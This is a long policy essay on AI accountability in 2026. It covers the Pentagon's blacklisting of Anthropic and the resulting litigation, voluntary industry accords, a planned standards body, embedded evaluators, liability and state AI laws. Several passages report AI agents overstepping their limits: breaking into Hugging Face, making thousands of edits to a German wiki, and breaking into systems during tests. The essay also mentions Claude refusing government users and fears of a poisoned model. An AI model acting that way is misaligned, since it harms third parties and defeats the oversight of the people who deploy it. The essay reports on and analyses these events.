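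At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

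Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the technology of what he called an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Shortly afterwards Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. Michael, who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei on the morning of 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal.

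### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In 2010 Congress passed what is now section 3252 of the armed forces code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

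Lin suspended the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Much of her evidence came from the government. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

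Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining reason to treat it differently was the department's lack of trust in Anthropic, which Lin attributed to the company's criticism.

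The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the government on the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September by two votes to one, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused government users more than once. The dispute about the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

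According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas read "manipulate" to cover what Anthropic does to Claude regardless of why, so he didn't need to find that the company meant any harm. Anthropic's assurance that it had no remote off switch did not satisfy him, because the company trains each new version and the department could not keep using an old one forever. He also rejected the free speech claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

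Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert products by deception, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a lawyer at a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, quotes her warning about the majority's reading. Under that reading, a contractor willing to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

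The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The rulings do differ on motive, but Lin considered the designation together with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which are strong evidence of a wish to punish, while the appeals court reviewed a single procurement decision. The department could have had a sound reason to want another supplier and also have wanted to punish this one as a warning to others.

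On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

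### What it cost to part

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, so by its own figures the punishment was at least twenty times the contract's annual value. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the FDA.

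Lin's March order then limited the damage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions in lost business. The claim is hard to check because the company was growing quickly at the time, and nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the designation. Investors who bought its shares in November evidently did not expect the blacklist to ruin it.

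Government lawyers had meanwhile narrowed what the section 3252 designation meant. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that they told Lin's court defence contractors could keep using Claude for other work. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told them not to. These restrictions were much narrower than Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity with the company.

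The dispute hurt the government too, though less than it hurt Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove a model that its secretary had praised. Agencies with no part in the dispute, such as the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, blocked Claude within days. Contractors that had built Claude into their products faced having to redesign them. The September ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but other parts of the government kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos throughout.

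The Pentagon also found a replacement within hours of the break, when OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI and the department said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. As a competitor, he had a reason to criticize the deal, and the safeguards may be better than he thought. Anthropic's stand may also have helped OpenAI to get them.

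Even so, the episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes developers will restrain the state. Anthropic put billions of dollars at risk by refusing, but it could not keep the Pentagon from getting a comparable system elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can corrupt them all. But having several suppliers also makes it easy for a government to get round one that refuses. A refusal would restrain a government only if nearly all the leading developers joined it, and the others have seen from Anthropic's experience what refusing might cost them.

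### Leverage, but not for safety

The dispute is good evidence that the American state is stronger than one of its leading AI companies, but poor evidence that the state holds such companies to account. Officials asked Anthropic to remove limits that it had adopted partly for safety. They did not ask it to show that Claude was safe, explain its testing or hand over its records. Hegseth said nothing at the February meeting about Claude being unsafe, and Michael's memo about its dangers is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the punishment.

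The government made this demand as a customer. Any large buyer may insist on its own terms and go elsewhere if the seller refuses, and Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. But an ordinary buyer can't order the seller's other customers to leave. Lin concluded that officials had used "sovereign power, not contractual power" after the demand failed, because they had shut Anthropic out of the whole federal government and tried to cut it off from companies whose dealings with it had nothing to do with the military.

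Governments could use the same leverage to improve safety. To learn more about frontier models, a government could refuse to buy any whose developer withheld its test logs or failed to report incidents. The June order on Fable and Mythos came closer to this, since it at least concerned a danger to the public and led to a promise of testing before release.

The government did have to answer for its actions. Lin made officials produce their record, compared their reasons with their emails and overruled them. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability quite closely. The process worked because the target was a rich company with excellent lawyers and a strong interest in suing. A small supplier, or a company that could not survive a few months without federal money, might have signed instead.

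Courts also hesitate when a government mentions war. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and did not want judges managing military supplies "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Every frontier model is opaque in this way, so if opacity and a lack of trust are enough to justify exclusion, a defense secretary could probably exclude any developer that annoys the government.

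### Pressure on the cautious and on the testers

When Trump announced the ban in February, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies replaced its products. He has also threatened firms that slow down AI development. A developer that finds something alarming in a new model may want to delay its release for more tests. If the president treats delay as disloyalty, the developer has a reason to release the model anyway, or not to run the tests. A burden of proof like the one for medicines gives the developer a reason to run the tests and to hold the model back until they are done.

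The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. An FTC investigation can be ordinary oversight. It can force a company to hand over documents, which is part of what critics of the companies want a regulator to be able to do. It can also be used to pressure a company that has offended the president. Outsiders will find it hard to tell oversight from political pressure as long as the president can dismiss the commissioners at will.

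There are similar doubts about CAISSI, the testing centre. In November the Associated Press, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the White House had become involved in the centre's work. According to the story, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

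Presidents are entitled to know what their agencies are doing, and a White House that ignored the results of AI tests would be worse. The problem is the informality. A court or a congressional committee can later examine a written instruction, but if White House staff hear about test results first and privately, they could use them to reward or punish companies without leaving a record. Even the suspicion of this could make developers less willing to show the centre their models.

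### Bringing the developers inside the state

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act pointed towards state ownership, a more drastic step than a blacklist. A state that can make a company supply its product on the state's terms already has some of the control that ownership would give it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as humans. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that Washington would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought it might do so through a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies.

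A merged project would solve several of the problems critics of the companies describe. Officials would own the logs they now have to request. Shareholders could no longer press for an early release, and developers could pause to fix a problem without falling behind a domestic rival. The project would also be easier to protect from foreign spies, which was one of Aschenbrenner's main concerns.

But a single government project would put the developer, its biggest customer and its regulator under one president. Hegseth could then have removed the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons with a memo. Anthropic would not have been there to refuse or to sue, and the public might never have learned that anyone objected. Unhappy staff could resign, but they would have no rival laboratory to join, and secrecy laws might stop them from explaining why they left. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson examined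 whether Western developers should be merged into a single project and tentatively concluded that they should not, largely because it would concentrate power.

The United States has tried something like this before. From the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating it. The commission worked through private contractors, including General Electric, which ran the commission's plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. In December 1949 the plant's operators deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine into the air as part of a secret military experiment, which people living downwind did not find out about until 1986.

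Those who favour public control can reply that private developers hardly protect anyone from the state, given how quickly the Pentagon replaced Anthropic. Aschenbrenner thinks that if somebody must command extremely powerful AI, a constitution, courts and a military chain of command are safer than a chief executive's good intentions. Katsas reasoned similarly about Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. Voters can remove a president, but most have no say in who runs Anthropic. This argument is serious, but it relies on elections, courts and soldiers' willingness to disobey, all of which Davidson and colleagues think AI could weaken.

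A separate agency could regulate a publicly owned AI developer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, runs nuclear power plants under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order them to shut down. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the plants that make nuclear weapons. Its staff can inspect the sites, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. An AI project run for national security would probably be more like the weapons plants than the power plants, with inspectors who had wide access but little power to stop work.

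## The view that industry bodies, markets and courts are enough

Many people in the AI industry, and usually the Trump administration, want AI developers to set safety standards together. Outside evaluators would check their work, and customers, investors and courts would punish developers that did badly. People who fear both the companies and the state can hold this view, because it divides the checking among bodies that neither controls.

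The people who build AI systems understand them best, which is an argument for letting them write the rules. Trump said in September 2026 that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Laws also go out of date quickly. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas of a House task force on AI that reported less than two years earlier. A Speaker who can't get agreement on a bill has a reason to say this, but AI does change a lot in two years.

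Private standards also have a respectable history. Fire insurers helped pay for Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, because faulty electrical goods were burning down buildings they had insured. American shops and building inspectors still look for its mark.

Reputation already has some effect on AI developers. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. OpenAI has postponed going public until it can "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

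But a company's reputation suffers only from what people find out. OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, and outside researchers uncovered it. Even the incidents that became public don't seem to have hurt the company much. In late September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

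### Private regulators that compete for customers

The most developed version of this view gives the state a larger role than many of its supporters would like. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what regulation should achieve and let private firms work out how. The system would have five steps:

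1. The government sets goals that it can measure, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to regulate, and must show that their methods can meet the goals.
3. The law requires every developer to hire a licensed regulator, but lets it choose which one.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients, monitors them and penalises those that break the rules.
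5. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the goals.

A regulator that invents a cheaper or less disruptive test will win clients, so regulators have a reason to invest in better methods. They can also pay higher salaries than a government agency can. The licence is meant to stop them from attracting clients by being lenient, since losing it would end their business.

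Government oversight of private regulators would work better for cars than for frontier AI. Cars crash every day, so a government could soon see which regulator's clients had fewer accidents. It can't compare AI regulators by catastrophes that haven't happened, so it would have to judge their methods, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to leave to the private sector.

A regulator paid by AI developers would also have very few clients. If it had three of similar size, it would lose a third of its income when one left, so it would be tempted to be lenient. Auditors have faced the same temptation. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

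A milder version would make joining voluntary and protect developers that joined from lawsuits over what users do with their models. This might be easier to pass, but it would weaken the pressure from courts that the wider view relies on. Developers that doubted such lawsuits could succeed would also have little reason to join.

### A "morally binding" accord

American developers have so far accepted a much looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

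*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should set up. First, they should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, as should a third layer, an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

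The accord names only the board committee as a recipient. In Bovens's terms, managers would have to explain themselves to the company's directors, but the company would not have to explain itself to anyone outside. Even the directors may be in a weak position. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that oversees him.

The accord has no penalty for a breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving the public about their products. The accord allows for future laws only in vague terms. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success.

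It has had some effect. OpenAI cited it in November when letting in outside assessors. But the companies have kept signing general promises instead of more specific ones. In December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

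### A standards body without a supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea began with a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He proposed that developers submit new models to the body up to 30 days before release so that it could test them for dangerous abilities. This would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would become mandatory for releasing a model in the United States, giving the body control over which models could be released there.

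The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed the plan and it stalled, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's original report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

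SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the developers' voluntary promises mean in practice and certify auditors. In September its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some thought the Commerce Department's testing centre had too few resources for the job. The planners were considering several people for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the former Trump adviser Sriram Krishnan, but had not yet approached all of them.

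The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers pay for it, but the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. FINRA also works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

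When FINRA wants to change a rule, it sends the text and its reasons to the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open a longer inquiry, although it can extend the deadline. The SEC must consider whether the rule fits the purposes of the securities laws, including protecting investors, and whether the rule burdens competition unnecessarily. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend these within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

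The SEC supervises FINRA's punishments as well. A panel within FINRA hears the case against a broker, who can appeal to a higher FINRA council and then to the SEC. The SEC looks at the evidence afresh and can cancel or reduce a penalty it finds excessive. A broker who still objects can go to a federal appeals court. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

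No public body oversees SAFA the way the SEC oversees FINRA. No agency could reject a weak rule written by SAFA's founders or hear an appeal from a member that SAFA penalised unfairly, though the member could presumably leave. For now, SAFA would be funded by industry, like FINRA, but would lack the public supervisor and the legal duty to join that make FINRA more than a trade association.

Its supporters can reply that these could come later. FINRA's predecessor grew out of a voluntary association of investment bankers, and gained a legal basis only when Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations, and found that almost all began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks. These examples show that voluntary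 bodies can grow into stronger ones, but not how often they do, because those that failed are less likely to be on such a list.

SEC supervision does not guarantee that fraud will be found either. Both the SEC and FINRA examined Bernard Madoff's firm without discovering his fraud. However, FINRA had authority only over his brokerage, and he ran the fraud through his investment advice business.

### Evaluators inside the building

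On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently. They would have the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Hassabis said the direction was right, but neither statement commits a company to giving evaluators that access.

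Anthropic has largely kept its word. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, the organisation that found Anthropic's models improving at twice their earlier pace. Six METR staff got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this and can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some kinds of sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

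METR had already shown what an outsider can learn from a company's private documents. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was technically consistent with that figure but left a different impression. Readers could see METR's correction but not most of the evidence behind it.

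Anthropic compares the evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies to be a check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Kwak's worry about cultural capture applies here too. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence against capture, but a short partnership doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened the company's survival.

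Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year, about 20 times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The money could produce much better tests. But Accenture earns money both from Anthropic and from helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has two reasons not to alarm people about a leading supplier. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

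OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that OpenAI voluntarily chose good people for useful investigations, but that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as carrying out the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

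In July, before any of these promises, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that evaluators saw models only at a company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. The METR arrangement improves on this by making access continuous, but access is still at the company's discretion.

### When a promise becomes expensive

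Anthropic has already withdrawn a safety promise that was more important than access for evaluators. In 2023 it adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if other companies did not.

Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its influence over the technology. The regulation it had hoped for had also not arrived. Tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and one company could hardly provide some of the strongest safeguards alone.

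These reasons have some merit, since stopping alone could well achieve little. Anthropic also announced the change instead of quietly ignoring its old policy. But the promise was meant for this situation, in which stopping would be costly and rivals would carry on. Customers, investors or governments that had relied on the promise could do nothing about the change.

Defenders of voluntary standards can answer that this is why the industry needs a body like SAFA. Each company gives up less by making a promise if its rivals make the same one. But this helps only if members find it hard to leave, because a company that thinks it is about to lose the race has the same reason to quit a group as it had to drop its own policy.

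Contracts could make companies' promises harder to withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could sign a contract that lets an outsider stop a decision, even before any law requires it. A large customer could also make its purchase conditional on a right to see test results. Courts could then enforce these terms. Without a contract or a statute, courts can sometimes punish a company for lying about its safety measures, because consumer and securities laws forbid deception. But a company that openly changes its policy hasn't lied.

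### Rivals and antitrust law

Smaller companies fear that the biggest ones will write rules that suit themselves. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Like Stigler's truckers and railways, AI companies could use safety rules against their competitors.

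Companies in other industries have used standards bodies to block rival products. In 1980 an American fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the association's annual meeting, and it lost by four votes. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law.

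SAFA's planners don't expect to include Meta or most developers of openly available models in the first round of assessments. That would spare small firms the cost of the tests for now, but it would also leave them with little say in rules that could apply to them once their models became capable enough. Giving small firms and members of the public seats on the board would help. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry ones, although the Council on Foreign Relations warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

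Antitrust law may also forbid some of the most useful things a standards body could do. Competitors can usually share test methods and accident reports without much legal risk. Agreeing to delay releases is riskier because it looks like agreeing to restrict supply. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Huang's remark after the White House meeting that the developers were "moving together as one" could attract antitrust scrutiny.

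Public supervision can solve much of this problem. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange had broken antitrust law by making its members cut off two outside dealers without a hearing. The SEC then had no power to review that kind of decision. In 1975 the court let the exchange fix its members' commissions, largely because the SEC had the power to review those and was using it. So the antitrust objection is much stronger against the SAFA the companies are planning than against one with a supervisor like FINRA's. Congress could also grant an exemption, but it would probably want some control in return.

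### Losses that nobody can pay

Courts have a great advantage over regulators because they don't have to predict what will go wrong. They can make a company pay after it causes harm, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which might have revealed the warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly ignored before the Hugging Face break-in.

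That incident has already led to a class action against OpenAI in California. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't escape responsibility by saying its agents acted on their own. If they win, other developers will have to take more care over agents that act without anyone directing them. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

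The threat of lawsuits works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has, and a disaster that killed enough people might leave no working courts. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost to society is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is only $100 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would be twice the cost.

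Insurers could help with smaller risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded in 2025, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. An insurer like this has a financial reason to look for faults before it sells a policy. But other insurers have been backing away. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some business policies. They can cope with one large claim more easily than with thousands at once, and a flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. (Nuclear power had a similar problem, which Congress dealt with by pooling the operators' insurance and limiting their liability.)

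Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money.

Weil's method would require enormous punitive damages. In the example above, the developer ignores $900 million of expected harm. If the same release also carried a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident, a court would have to add $90 billion to the damages for that accident to make up the difference. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. For an accident that did $10 million of damage, that allows about $90 million, a thousandth of the $90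 billion needed.

Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake examines a model before its release. This would help with losses an insurer can bear. But an insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would lose the same amount in a $10 trillion catastrophe as in a $1 billion accident, so it would have no financial reason to treat the catastrophe as worse.

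## What governments can find out and order today

Critics of the AI companies say that governments can't find out what the companies are doing or stop them. People who fear the state more than the companies say that it can already do both, and people who trust industry bodies say that it rarely needs to. They disagree partly about facts, which vary a lot between countries and depend on whether a developer has released a model or only uses it internally. Internal use matters because most of the accidents that came to light in 2026 happened inside the companies, often during tests.

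### Tests by invitation

The US government's tests of AI models are mostly voluntary for developers. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling officials to design tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, and the officials finished the design on time in early August. Developers can decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would score the models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

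These tests cover one danger and measure what a model can do rather than how well its developer contains it. Containment had failed at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed break-ins by their agents shortly before.

CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, also depends on companies' consent. Since August 2024 it has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test new models before and after release, but it can't demand a model or delay its release. It doesn't need permission to test Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, and in September 2025 it published a detailed comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Testing is not entirely voluntary for Anthropic, which promised it in June when it wanted the controls on Fable and Mythos lifted.

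The US government's stronger powers come from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The June order took two models off the market within hours, although no AI law provides for that. On 14 October the FTC used its consumer protection powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, on the same day that the company was pitching its shares to investors, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

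The FTC can obtain a developer's internal records and question its executives about them, but it may use what it finds only to enforce the laws it is responsible for. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test has not obviously deceived or harmed a consumer. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general consumer protection powers. Instead, it gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

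The federal government used to have more direct access. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. Federal reporting is no longer compulsory because President Trump chose to revoke the order in January 2025.

### Two state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its rules to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report what the law calls critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

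The law also requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). It protects employees who work on these risks if they report concerns, and requires their employer to give them an anonymous way to do so.

The state receives summaries, though, and has no right to the test data behind them. It can't inspect a model or block a release. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these rules, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan was ambiguously worded and didn't require those safeguards in this case. Because The Midas Project couldn't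 sue, it could do little more than complain to the attorney general.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires them to register with an office in the state's financial regulator and renew every two years, so New York will have a list of the companies it oversees. The act does not protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

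The Trump administration wants to override laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override one, but the Speaker of the House has struggled to get agreement on a federal bill. A court could strike one down, but it would need a reason, such as a conflict with federal law or the Constitution. Until Congress or a court acts, developers have to obey the state laws.

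### The right to open the model

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only authority compared here with a legal right to examine a model itself. It gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control over a model.

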